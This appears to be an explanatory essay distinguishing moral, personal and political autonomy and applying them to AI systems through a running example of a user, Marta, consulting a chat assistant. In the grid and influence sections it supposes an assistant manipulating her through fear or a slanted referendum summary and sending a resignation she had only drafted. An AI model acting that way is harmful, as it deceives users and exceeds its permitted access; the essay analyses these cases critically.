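# Human autonomy and AI systems: moral, political and personal autonomy as distinct values

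## What autonomy means, and its moral, political and personal kinds

Autonomy is self-government, a person's capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are her own. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and it first described city-states that made their own laws. English speakers began to apply it to individuals only in the nineteenth century (Darwall 2006, *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*), and even then they meant several things by it. These differences matter in practice when we ask how AI systems should respect human autonomy. A chatbot that plans a woman's week and a program that scores her benefits claim bear on different parts of her self-government.

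Everyday talk blurs three kinds of autonomy that philosophers keep apart, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*:

- *Moral autonomy* is the capacity to reach and act on one's own judgement of what is right. A bookkeeper exercises it when her manager asks her to backdate an invoice and she thinks the request through, concludes that it would cheat the supplier, and refuses.
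- *Personal autonomy* is the capacity to decide how to live by one's own values, whatever their moral content. A solicitor exercises it when she leaves her firm to open a bakery, against her parents' advice, because she cares more about the work than about the income.
- *Political autonomy* is the standing and power of citizens to form political judgements, have them count and share in making the rules that bind them. A resident exercises it when he studies a plan to close the local school, argues against it at a public meeting and casts a vote that the council has to count.

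The words "whatever their moral content" distinguish personal autonomy from moral autonomy. A con artist who has examined his ambitions, decided he likes them and organised his life around them may have a great deal of personal autonomy. Most philosophers who work on the subject accept that there can be an "autonomous villain", a phrase from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative*. The political theorist Lucas Swaine objects to this result and proposes a replacement, "ethical autonomy", in which moral character tempers self-rule; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) includes his argument. Philosophers also dispute whether moral, political and personal autonomy are separate values, but the three ideas grew out of different problems, and that history explains much of the difference between them.

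### Rousseau, Kant and Mill

Jean-Jacques Rousseau defined moral freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself", though he never used the word "autonomy". He tied this freedom to civil liberty and to taking part in legislation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on normative autonomy, he worried about how anyone could keep it in a society where people depend on one another and some can dominate the rest.

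Immanuel Kant moved the idea of autonomy from society to the will, defining it as the property of the will "by which it is a law to itself". If a person took her principles from her appetites or her wish to be happy, something other than her will would be setting its law. Without those influences, nothing particular to her remains, so the only law her will can give itself is one that any rational being could also give. Kant concluded that she must act only on maxims (personal principles of action) that she can consistently will as universal law. This is the first formula of his Categorical Imperative. The bookkeeper could test the maxim "I will falsify dates whenever it helps my employer". If everyone acted on it, nobody would trust the date on an invoice, so a false date would gain her employer nothing.

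Kant calls the opposite of autonomy heteronomy, rule by a law from elsewhere. It includes obeying a priest or a prince simply because he commands it, and also acting on one's own feelings. If the bookkeeper refuses only because she is fond of the supplier, Kant would call her refusal heteronomous, even though nobody pressured her.

Kant defended the will's strict independence from inclination by placing the free will in a realm outside experience and its causal laws, and many critics find that metaphysics extravagant. Thomas Hill, a contemporary Kantian, treats this independence as a claim about what ought to count as a reason for acting. Darwall describes a looser current usage, in which moral autonomy means choosing in accord with one's own moral convictions or principles. A person can do this without ever having tried to universalise those principles.

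John Stuart Mill also didn't use the word "autonomy" in *On Liberty*, but he shaped the idea of personal autonomy. Someone whose desires and impulses are not his own, he wrote, "has no character, no more than a steam engine has a character". Kant thought that people who reason properly for themselves would arrive at principles everyone could share, whereas Mill didn't expect them to agree and valued their differences. For Mill, the solicitor's bakery matters because it is hers, whether or not any rational being would have opened one.

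### Two senses of political autonomy

Political autonomy has two senses, which also trace back to Mill and Rousseau. In the first, which draws on Mill's claim that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", a person has political autonomy when the state and her fellow citizens respect and heed her decisions. Liberal theorists mostly take this to mean that the state and other citizens must leave her alone unless they can justify interfering; Gerald Gaus calls this demand for justification the fundamental liberal principle. In the second sense, which comes from Rousseau, political autonomy is a share in making the law, or, as the political philosopher Rainer Forst puts it, a right to participate in collective self-rule.

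A person can have personal autonomy without political autonomy, or the reverse. A tolerant monarch might let a subject make her own choices about religion, work and property but give her no say in the laws. A citizen of a democracy can vote in every election and still see the majority ban her trade. Jürgen Habermas nevertheless argues that each kind of autonomy depends on the other. Citizens can deliberate about the law only if individual rights protect them, and those rights get their legitimacy from public deliberation among the people who live under them.

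Forst distinguishes five kinds of autonomy rather than the usual three: moral, ethical, legal, political and social. Ethical autonomy concerns a person's own idea of the good life, legal autonomy protects her from having values forced on her, and social autonomy is having the means to be an equal member of the community. Social autonomy matters because a right to vote gives little self-government to someone too poor to use it. The right also gives little to someone who has had no chance to form a view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, citizens' agreement to shared principles counts in liberal theories of legitimacy only if they could have rejected the principles, and could judge them competently and with adequate information. Political autonomy should therefore be defined to include forming political judgements as well as having them counted.

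### Competence, authenticity and the hierarchy of desires

Since the 1970s, most philosophical work on autonomy has been about personal autonomy. The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin began this work by asking which decisions deserve protection from paternalism, which is interference with a person against her will for her own good. They answered that a decision deserves protection when it is rooted in the person's own values and commitments. A choice she makes in a moment of weakness, against values she consciously holds, has a weaker claim to protection.

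Later theorists divide the requirements for autonomy into two kinds. Competence conditions require abilities such as reasoning and self-control, along with adequate information. Authenticity conditions specify what makes a desire or value a person's own rather than merely instilled in her. A person can meet one kind without meeting the other. A man with severe depression may know exactly what he cares about but be unable to act on any of it. A medical student may have all the required abilities but be pursuing her father's ambition rather than her own.

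The second failure is much harder to define. John Christman proposes a test of alienation, which Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) adopt in part in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*. Suppose the student reflected on her ambition for a sustained period, in a range of conditions, taking into account how she came to have it. If she could still fit it into an acceptable story of her own life, the ambition is authentically hers, even though her father started it; otherwise, it is not.

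Frankfurt's answer came first and remains the reference point. He set it out in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* next to his own criticism of it. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire, such as wanting, or not wanting, to want a cigarette. Frankfurt gave most weight to one kind of second-order desire, the second-order volition, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to move him to take it.

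Frankfurt then imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win, so when the craving wins instead, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own has moved him. The "wanton" addict may be clever about getting the drug, but has no preference about which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt concluded that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would win whatever he wanted, but that he takes the drug freely, because the will that moves him is the will he wants to have.

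Frankfurt's hierarchical account was about free will and personhood, but its structure also applies to autonomy. On this account, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it at a higher level, and she acts autonomously when such a desire moves her. A smoker who wishes he did not want to smoke but cannot stop lacks autonomy with respect to smoking.

The wanton also helps to separate human autonomy from the engineering sense of the word. Engineers call a car or a software agent "autonomous" when it does its job without a human directing each step. Human autonomy depends on which ends are a person's own, a question that need not arise for a machine, however skilfully it plans.

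The hierarchy has a well-known weakness. Suppose the smoker's wish to be rid of his craving determines what he really wants. That wish is itself a desire, so something must explain why it, and not the craving, represents what he really wants. If the explanation is a third-order desire endorsing the second, the third needs explaining in the same way, and so on without end. If the series stops, his autonomy rests on a desire he has never endorsed. Watson made this objection in his 1975 essay "Free Agency". He argued that a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too, since higher-order volitions are simply more desires, and adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders".

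Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He allowed that there is "no theoretical limit" to the series of higher-order desires, but held that a person can end it without arbitrariness by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson replied that this merely stipulates that the series will end. In later work Frankfurt explained a decisive commitment as one made without reservation, when the person sees no reason to keep deliberating. He conceded that she might still be mistaken, but said that anyone who deliberates runs that risk.

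*Disputing Autonomy* (Anderson 2008) divides hierarchical theorists by their response to the regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman rely on the structure of a person's attitudes, while Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele rely on how she formed them. Watson himself replaced the hierarchy of desires with a distinction between wanting and valuing. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. She can step back from any one of them only by relying on others, and if she stepped back from all of them she would have no standpoint left. This is a better way to end the regress than simply refusing to continue it, although Watson admits in a footnote that his account does no better than Frankfurt's with someone whose values come from brainwashing.

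Another possible foundation for autonomy is the desire to govern oneself, since nobody who acts could disown it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), if this desire lies behind every action, it also lies behind compulsive ones, so its presence can't be what distinguishes autonomous actions from compulsive ones.

The regress seriously weakens the claim that owning a desire consists only in endorsing it. The claim is also doubtful because people have many traits that are clearly their own but that they don't approve of, such as a short temper or a weakness for gossip. Endorsement is more plausible as evidence of whether a person is governing herself. If she would repudiate a desire after careful thought, that is strong evidence that acting on it is not self-government, whichever theory of the self turns out to be right.

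### Procedural, substantive and relational accounts

The theories described so far place no limit on what an autonomous person may want. On a procedural account, autonomy depends on how a person reached a choice, not on what they chose. *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a typical version, on which autonomy is the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, revise them where there is reason to, and act on those one endorses. The best reason for such an account is that reasonable people disagree deeply about how to live. A nun who has thought hard about her vow of obedience governs herself as much as a freelance photographer does, and a definition that excluded her would impose someone else's idea of a good life.

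The standard problem case for proceduralists is a woman who has grown up believing that husbands have authority over wives. She reflects on the belief, finds nothing wrong with it and lives by it. Nobody stops her from thinking clearly, so she passes the procedural tests. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that she is fully self-governing, and they turn to a substantive account, a theory on which choosing certain things or living under certain conditions, such as servility, rules out autonomy however the choice was reached. Their best argument is that oppression can shape the standards people use when they reflect, so that even flawless reflection only confirms the beliefs that oppression taught them.

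Substantive accounts vary in strength. Susan Wolf requires the ability to tell right from wrong. Paul Benson's more moderate account requires only that a person regard herself as worthy to act, which rules out utter submissiveness but doesn't require any particular values. One objection to the stronger accounts is that they make moral autonomy part of personal autonomy. Another is that they may be so demanding that hardly anyone counts as autonomous.

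Relational autonomy is the view that autonomy depends on social relations and recognition, or partly consists in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that the term covers feminist reworkings of autonomy that reject the picture of a self-sufficient, isolated individual. A relational theorist may or may not be a proceduralist. The best reason for the view is that people depend on others for the abilities autonomy requires. Children learn from others to reflect and to trust their own judgement, and adults can lose that trust when the people around them treat their opinions as worthless. The view still allows for a solitary life. Marilyn Friedman accepts that a person shaped by family and society may autonomously choose to become a hermit.

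The two halves of the definition, "depends on" and "partly consists in", are separate claims, and the first is far easier to accept. If autonomy partly consists in social recognition, then people who escaped from slavery would have lacked autonomy, even though they trusted their own judgement while everyone with power over them denied that they had any. It seems truer to say that they governed themselves under conditions that made doing so extraordinarily hard. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) raises a related objection to accounts that make good social conditions part of autonomy itself. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, and autonomy is also what limits paternalism, then the usual bar against overriding people's choices no longer protects them.

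Serene Khader and Emily McGill think substantive and procedural theorists often talk past each other, because substantive theorists want a concept that exposes oppression well, while proceduralists want one that respects many points of view, including the victim's. If so, a procedural test is safer for deciding whether to override someone's choice, because it does not let strangers disqualify her for having values they consider wrong, but it misses too much when used to decide whether her circumstances are fair to her.

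### How much autonomy, and over what

Joel Feinberg distinguished four things people mean when they call someone autonomous: she has the capacity to govern herself, she actually does so, she lives up to an ideal of self-government, or she has a right to sovereignty over her own life. A hostage, for example, keeps the capacity and the right but is mostly prevented from governing herself.

Basic autonomy is often confused with ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Any plausible account of it must include most adults, because equal political standing and protection from paternalism are commonly thought to depend on it. Ideal autonomy is the goal of living as authentically and as free from distorting influence as possible, which perhaps nobody achieves. Almost everyone falls short of it through bias, habit or haste,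 so a rule that protected only ideally autonomous choices would permit interference with almost everyone.

Darwall's broccoli example shows why the lower threshold matters so much. Parents may reasonably press a small child to eat her greens. But if she comes home in middle age and they urge broccoli on her over her protests, they wrong her, even if they are right about her health. They fail to respect her authority to make her own choices, and she does not have to be an ideal chooser to have that authority.

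Autonomy also varies in scope. Rubel and colleagues describe Ali, who runs most of her life as she pleases but whose employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for a change. She is autonomous over her life as a whole but not in this one matter. Bari's situation is the reverse. Her family and her isolated community expect her to cook, care for her relatives and obey her husband, but they leave her plenty of latitude in how she does it. She makes many small decisions within a life she had little part in choosing, so counting her daily choices would badly overstate her autonomy.

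Autonomy also differs from freedom, which in its usual negative sense is the absence of obstacles to doing what one wants. Autonomy concerns whether those wants are one's own. A compulsive gambler with money and a casino nearby faces no obstacle to gambling, but may be acting on a desire he wishes he didn't have. A political prisoner can hold convictions that are wholly her own, though whether she is fully autonomous depends on the theory. Christman would consider her competence and her relation to her values, whereas Marina Oshana, who makes social conditions part of autonomy, would not call a person self-governing while others control her life. The distinction is less clear for "positive" freedom, the power to achieve one's ends, which some writers following Isaiah Berlin describe in terms that make it nearly the same as personal autonomy.

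## Deciding which kind of autonomy is at stake

Suppose Marta asks a chat assistant, in the same week, whether to leave her job at a housing association, whether it would be wrong to report a friend there who claims for overtime he hasn't worked, and how to vote in a referendum on a congestion charge for her city. Her personal autonomy is at stake in the job question, which concerns how to live by her own values. Her moral autonomy is at stake in the question about her friend, which concerns what is right, and her political autonomy is at stake in the referendum question, which concerns a rule that will bind everyone in the city.

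The assistant could easily do well on one question and badly on another. If the three kinds of autonomy are separate values, a developer who has made sure that the assistant respects Marta's choice of career can't infer that it also respects her as a voter, and needs to check each kind separately.

### Three values or one

The case for treating moral, political and personal autonomy as distinct is that a person can lack any one of them and have the other two. A subject of a tolerant monarch may run her own life and think for herself about right and wrong, but she lacks political autonomy because she has no say in how she is governed. An engineer who plans his own life and takes an active part in politics lacks moral autonomy if he accepts his priest's answer to every moral question without asking why. A woman who reaches her own moral judgements and votes on them lacks personal autonomy if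 she has never examined the career and the marriage that her parents chose for her.

Taylor (2005), in *Kantian Personal Autonomy*, finds that theorists of personal autonomy agree that it is distinct from moral autonomy, though they disagree about much else. He quotes David Johnston, who argues that a person can be morally autonomous without habitually appraising her own values and projects. To show that a person can also be personally autonomous without being morally autonomous, Taylor gives the example of a self-aware and authentic mass murderer. Joseph Raz objects that Kant shrinks self-authorship "to a vanishing point", because on Kant's view all rational people would give themselves the same principles. Onora O'Neill, who defends Kant, also wants to keep his idea of autonomy separate from the modern one.

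These cases show that each kind of autonomy can fail without the others failing, but the kinds may still have something in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers conclude that "autonomy" names different things in different contexts, while others see one concept with separable dimensions. The obvious candidate for a common core is the bare idea of acting on considerations of one's own.

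Waldron (2005), in *Moral Autonomy and Personal Autonomy*, accepts the distinction but thinks defenders of personal autonomy give too little attention to the overlaps. On his account, people value the two for different purposes. Personal autonomy is a way of understanding a person's interest as being in charge of her life and choosing which of her desires to follow. Moral autonomy concerns how her pursuit of her own ends relates to other people's pursuit of theirs. Everyone agrees that moral autonomy requires rational deliberation and self-control. Personal autonomy requires them too, because a person needs them to choose among her desires, though they can seem out of place in an ideal about finding one's own good life.

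Taylor finds this overlap in Kant's writing about prudence. Kant describes a man with gout who gives up his long-term health for the pleasure of a drink. A prudent man would have ranked the two desires and controlled the lesser one, which is very close to what modern theorists ask of an autonomous person. Taylor concedes that Kant would still have counted prudence as heteronomy, partly because desires change too much to provide a law. Taylor therefore looks for a Kantian personal autonomy in the duties to perfect oneself and to help others.

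In *Kant’s Conception of Personal Autonomy*, Paul Formosa objects that this leaves out most of what people mean by running their own lives, since most of their plans are permissible but not duties. He proposes a single account that covers both duties and merely permissible plans. On this account, a desire may suggest an end, such as painting a landscape this weekend, and a person wills that end autonomously if she adopts it on the condition that it is compatible with everyone's dignity. If her child falls ill and she stops painting to drive the child to the doctor, she shows that her commitment to painting was conditional.

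Formosa's account is elegant, but if respect for others is a condition of willing autonomously, then neither the mass murderer nor an ordinary con artist has personal autonomy. Anyone deciding whether to respect a person's choice would first have to decide whether the choice was moral. Shared abilities can explain the overlap without this consequence. This explanation allows one kind of autonomy to fail while another remains intact, but it also suggests that damage to one could affect another. If Marta got out of the habit of deliberating about her own life, she might also deliberate worse about her friend, though that is a guess about psychology that imagined cases can't settle.

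### Gaus and Forst on what people owe each other

Political theory also raises the question of which kind of autonomy comes first. Gaus (2005), in *The Place of Autonomy within Liberalism*, argues that his fundamental liberal principle, that interference must be justified, presupposes morally autonomous agents in Kant's sense. If people could act only on their desires, telling someone that she had no justification for interfering would be pointless, because she could not hold back for that reason. Gaus holds that a law that interferes with people must be justifiable to everyone, and he treats this requirement as a version of the categorical imperative.

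The argument so far does not require citizens to create original lives for themselves. Gaus then argues that liberal morality also implies one interpretation of personal autonomy, but he derives it from moral autonomy, so it is a consequence of his liberalism and not its foundation. If he is right, a society in which most people choose their own careers could still lack what liberal politics needs, because too few of them could recognise a claim against themselves.

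Forst (1998), in *Sobre la libertad política*, derives his five kinds of autonomy from the idea that a person is autonomous when she acts on reasons and can answer for them. The kinds differ in whom she has to answer to.

On moral questions, a person answers to everyone her action affects, and she may not claim for herself what she would refuse to them. On ethical questions, she listens to the people who matter to her, but the final responsibility is hers, and a reason may have a weight for her that it has for nobody else. As a legal person, she answers only to the law, so she is free to ignore her neighbours' ideals and even to be irrational. As a citizen, she shares responsibility for the law with the other citizens. Social autonomy differs from these four kinds because it consists of the means to exercise them.

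Forst's scheme explains well both what the kinds of autonomy share and how they differ. He treats autonomy as one concept that takes different forms in different settings, and he insists that no form should dominate the others. His ethical autonomy is close to personal autonomy. In *Political Liberty* (2005), he contrasts political autonomy with the broader liberty that people can claim as citizens.

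The scheme also provides a practical test, which is to ask whom Marta would owe an explanation. If she leaves her job, she owes one mainly to herself and perhaps to her partner. If she reports her friend, she owes him an explanation, and if she keeps quiet, she owes one to the tenants whose rents pay for his overtime. When she votes, she shares responsibility for a charge that other people will have to pay. This test works better than sorting by topic because a question about a job can become a moral one. If Marta's departure would leave a disabled tenant without help halfway through an eviction case, she owes that tenant an explanation too.

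A single right can also serve several kinds of autonomy at once. Forst's example is freedom of expression, which people need to develop their own identity, take part in politics and argue about morality. Anyone assessing a proposed limit on it therefore has to consider all three kinds.

Forst also distinguishes first-order from second-order ethical autonomy, which matters for advice about how to live. A first-order conception is a particular doctrine about the good life, for example that one should be original, follow a coherent plan, or obey God. Second-order autonomy is the ability to live by any such doctrine, reflect on it and revise it. Forst wants the law to protect this ability without imposing a first-order doctrine. The same approach seems right for a chat assistant. If it answered every question about work by advising people to follow their passion, it would be promoting a doctrine,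 even if the advice sounded liberating.

### Moral autonomy against political authority

The kinds of autonomy can also conflict. Robert Paul Wolff makes a stark argument for this in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970), which comes from his defence of anarchism. He first separates authority from power. A robber with a gun has power over his victim, but a state that sends a tax bill also claims a right to be obeyed. Wolff defines obeying as doing what someone says because they say it.

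He then argues that people who can reason about their choices have a duty to take responsibility for them, which means making the final decision themselves. They can still learn from others, as a mathematician learns from colleagues by hearing arguments she would not have thought of but can recognise as valid. But on moral questions, a responsible person can't simply accept what others say, as one accepts an explorer's reports of places one has never seen.

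She doesn't have to defy every order, either. On a sinking ship she may do what the captain says because people would die in the confusion otherwise, but she would do the same for a passenger if everyone were following his orders. She is complying with the captain without granting him any authority. Wolff concludes that if people have a continuing duty to be as autonomous as possible, no state's subjects are morally bound to obey it, and anarchism is the only political doctrine consistent with autonomy.

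*A Critique of Pure Anarchism* (2020) attacks Wolff's account of legitimacy, but his account of the duty to decide everything for oneself looks at least as vulnerable. Wolff admits that he forfeits his autonomy with regard to his health when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, and he considers this reasonable. He even wonders whether it is ever reasonable not to do so in a world of technical expertise. If a person may sensibly defer to a doctor about treatment, the duty has exceptions, and Wolff needs a further argument that deferring to a legislature about traffic or taxes can't be one of them.

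Moral and political autonomy can still conflict. Political autonomy, as a share in making common rules, is worth little if each citizen follows only the rules she would have chosen alone. Marta may vote against the congestion charge because she thinks it unjust to poorer drivers, lose, and then face a law she judges to be morally wrong. Her moral autonomy then conflicts with the majority's political autonomy, which could hardly happen if the two were the same value.

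Wolff's contrast between the mathematician and the explorer is also useful outside anarchism. When the assistant tells Marta that reporting her friend would be right, it may be giving her an argument she can check or a verdict she can only take on trust, and she can't always tell which from the wording.

### Other ways of dividing autonomy

Several writers on technology divide autonomy by its conditions rather than by what a person governs. The philosopher Carina Prunkl uses two dimensions. *Authenticity*, the internal dimension, requires that the beliefs, values and motives behind a person's actions are her own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. *Agency*, the external dimension, requires that she can make and carry out choices that matter in her life, which depends on her freedoms and options. Prunkl's authenticity dimension is broader than the authenticity conditions in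 most theories of autonomy because it also includes competence conditions.

A thought experiment by El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues isolates agency. Two self-driving cars travel along a narrow lane. Adam, in front, is nervous and keeps braking, which delays Beatrix behind him, but he doesn't dare to brake when her car is very close. Her car, trained to arrive as soon as it safely can, might learn to stay close so that he never brakes. This would leave Adam's desires unchanged but stop him from acting on them.

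Agency and authenticity affect each other. Jon Elster describes a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. He calls this adaptive preference formation, in which a person comes to want only what is on offer. Recommendation systems could have a similar effect, since they select what a user sees from far more than she could look through. In experiments by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, an algorithm's recommendations significantly influenced how people rated videos. If narrow options change what a person wants, limiting her agency also threatens her authenticity.

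In her chapter *Relational autonomy*, Catriona Mackenzie describes three distinct but causally interacting dimensions of autonomy. *Self-governance* is making choices that fit one's own values and commitments. *Self-determination* is having the freedoms and opportunities to direct one's life. These two correspond closely to Prunkl's two. The third, *self-authorisation*, is regarding oneself as having the authority to make such choices. Its three conditions are being accountable to others, holding attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust, and receiving recognition from other people. *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie’s relational theory of autonomy* sets out seven conditions in total, these three plus competence, authenticity, freedom and opportunity.

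Boro, Lucchini and Lagos (2025), in *Automating Autonomy*, apply each dimension to a technology. Their example for self-determination is the smart meter. Some British energy companies aimed their pilot schemes at poor communities, and some families could be forced to install a meter costing £400. Even if lower bills eventually repaid the cost, the companies would have imposed both the goal of saving energy and the means. For self-authorisation, they describe a diabetic patient who knows from experience how certain foods affect her energy, but whose health chatbot discounts this knowledge because it doesn't match predictions from her blood glucose. Her values are intact and nobody forbids her anything, but she may stop trusting her own authority over her body. Prunkl's two dimensions don't easily capture that loss of trust.

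Boro and colleagues are less convincing on self-governance, the internal side of autonomy. They treat it as damaged in Iran, where the authorities have used traffic cameras to enforce compulsory veiling on women drivers. But a driver who knows how she wants to dress, and whom the state punishes for it, has lost a freedom, even though her values may still be entirely her own. The cameras might in time change what women want or dare to want, which would be an internal harm, but showing this would take separate evidence.

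Udo Pesch offers another threefold division in *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), by van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues. He distinguishes agency, people's ability to make intentional decisions; freedom, the political demand that they be able to choose without outside interference; and responsibility, the moral demand that they be able to give reasons for their choices. In his view, people can be free because they can decide responsibly.

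Pesch's three conceptions don't map well onto personal, political and moral autonomy, though they look similar. His "freedom" covers being left alone but not taking part in making the law. His "agency" is a capability inside the person, whereas Prunkl's "agency" depends largely on conditions outside the person, so two teams could both promise to protect agency and build quite different things. He does show that designers can design for the wrong conception of autonomy, a mistake that is easy to miss when using the other schemes. Janna van Grunsven and Sabine Roeser argue that many technologies for disabled people aim to let them live as much as possible like people without disabilities. Such a device may give someone who has developed her own way of doing things a kind of independence she never wanted, and interfere with the kind she had.

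### Crossing the kinds with the dimensions

We can use both the kinds and the dimensions of autonomy because they distinguish different things. The kind depends on what a person is governing: her own life, her moral conduct, or the rules she shares with others. The dimension depends on where her self-government fails. Any kind can fail in either dimension, as Marta's three questions illustrate.

| Kind | Failure of authenticity | Failure of agency |
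|---|---|---|
| Personal: should she leave her job? | The assistant plays on her fear of unemployment, and she stays for reasons she would reject if she saw how she came to hold them. | She decides to leave, but the screening software that local employers share wrongly rejects all her applications. |
| Moral: would it be wrong to report her friend? | She adopts the assistant's verdict without understanding the reasons for it, and takes it for her own conviction. | She concludes that she ought to report him, but her employer's automated system accepts reports only from managers. |
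| Political: how should she vote? | The assistant gives a slanted summary of the congestion charge, and her opinion follows the slant. | She makes up her mind, but a faulty identity check removes her from the electoral roll. |

In this grid, the assistant causes every failure of authenticity, and other systems cause every failure of agency. An assistant could also cause a failure of agency if, for example, it had access to Marta's email and sent a resignation she had only drafted. But a developer who examined only conversations would miss the failures of agency shown here, which make up half the grid.

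The failure of agency under moral autonomy is the most debatable entry in the grid. For Kant, moral autonomy belongs to the will, and a broken reporting system does not change Marta's will. The entry belongs only if moral autonomy includes being able to act on one's judgement. Anyone who accepts Mackenzie's scheme could add a third column for failures of self-authorisation, such as Marta coming to think that questions like these are no longer hers to answer.

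### Sorting a concern about autonomy

Prunkl found that policy documents on AI use "human autonomy" for quite different concerns. The European Commission's expert group on AI says that AI systems should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Another set of European principles calls for control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them, and Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls write about protecting people's power to decide. An engineer who has to follow all of these gets no explanation of what they share or why they differ. Asking four questions in order prevents most of the confusion.

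1. **Whose autonomy is it?** Guidelines often say that "humans" should keep the power to decide. A company could satisfy that by giving its own staff a stop button, which does nothing for the benefits claimant whose case the system scores.
2. **Whom would the person owe reasons for her choice?** The answer usually identifies the kind of autonomy. An assistant that skips this question may treat a vote like a purchase. It might advise Marta on the congestion charge purely by working out what she would pay, as if nobody else had to live with the result.
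3. **Does the problem lie in forming the choice or in carrying it out?** A ban on manipulation won't restore Marta to the electoral roll, and a right to appeal against her removal won't correct a slanted summary. Policies that treat autonomy as one thing tend to offer one of these remedies for both problems.
4. **Does the problem come from how people built the system or from how they use it?** A facial recognition system can work exactly as its engineers intended and still help a government to watch its opponents. Engineers who look only for design faults will find nothing to repair, when what citizens need is a limit on where and why the government may use it.

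## Judging whether an influence on opinions or decisions violates autonomy

When the assistant gives Marta a slanted summary of the congestion charge and her opinion follows the slant, it has influenced her. Her sister, who complained about bus fares over dinner, and the local newspaper have also influenced her. People get most of their opinions from parents, teachers, friends and strangers, so if influence alone destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. We need a test that separates the influences that leave Marta governing herself from the ones that violate her autonomy.

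Some tests depend on what the influencer does, such as hiding the influence or exploiting a weakness. Others depend on whether the resulting belief or desire is the person's own. The two kinds of test can give different results, because someone may see through a dishonest appeal and ignore it, or may end up with views that are not her own through an influence that nobody intended.

### Five kinds of influence

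Suppose the company behind a fitness app wants Marta to renew her subscription. It has at least five ways to go about it:

- *Rational persuasion* offers her reasons that she can think about and evaluate. The company shows her how often she has used the app and what each workout cost.
- *Nudging* changes the setting in which she chooses, in order to influence the choice. The company makes renewal the default and puts a button for cancelling next to it.
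- *Deception* gives her a false belief. The company tells her that the price will double at midnight, which is untrue.
- *Manipulation*, on one leading account, influences her covertly by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. The company has worked out from her data that she feels worst about her body on Sunday evenings, and it sends the renewal offer then.
- *Coercion* constrains her options until only one is rational. The company threatens to publish her weight if she cancels.

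These definitions follow *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which treats persuasion as almost always acceptable and coercion as almost never acceptable. The paper counts deception as a special case of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly.

Nudges are harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, point out that the designer of any menu or app has to arrange the options somehow, and so can't avoid influencing people. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a bias rather than correcting it. A nutrition label isn't manipulative by this standard, because it gives shoppers information and encourages them to think. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it relies on diners taking what they see first without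 noticing why. It may still be justified if the health benefit is large enough.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as pressure too weak to count as coercion, and others as trickery. Susser and colleagues develop the trickery view into a definition with three parts. First, the manipulator acts intentionally. Second, the influence is covert, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own decision. Third, the influence works by exploiting a vulnerability, which may be a bias most people share or something particular to her.

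On their account, manipulation can damage autonomy by leading a person towards ends she hasn't chosen, or by leading her to act for reasons that aren't authentically hers. It damages the process of deciding, even when the result is good. If someone secretly manipulates a friend into exercising more, the friend is healthier but no longer understands why he acts as he does.

One objection is that people also manipulate each other openly. For example, a father tells his daughter that he will be miserable all winter if she takes a job abroad, and that he hopes this will stop her. She knows what he is doing, and she stays. Most people would call him manipulative, though he has hidden nothing.

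Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at covert influence. They argue that once a person knows someone is trying to influence her, she can take this into account like any other fact, so the influence becomes part of her own explanation of her choice. This answer is good when knowledge does restore control, but poor in the father's case, because his daughter may understand her guilt perfectly and still be unable to set it aside. In *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*, Klenk (2021) proposes instead that a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether his method shows the target any reasons for doing what he wants. Both the father and the fitness company meet this description. Whether knowledge restores control is partly an empirical question, and experiments with writing assistants provide direct evidence on it.

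### The hypnotist and the history of a desire

Frankfurt's test is whether a person endorses her desire at a higher level, regardless of what caused the desire. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man a desire to hand over his savings, and also a second-order volition that this desire should move him. The man hands over the money wholeheartedly and so passes the test, yet hardly anyone would say he was governing himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of manipulation. Present endorsement isn't enough for autonomy, because someone who can plant a desire may also be able to plant the endorsement.

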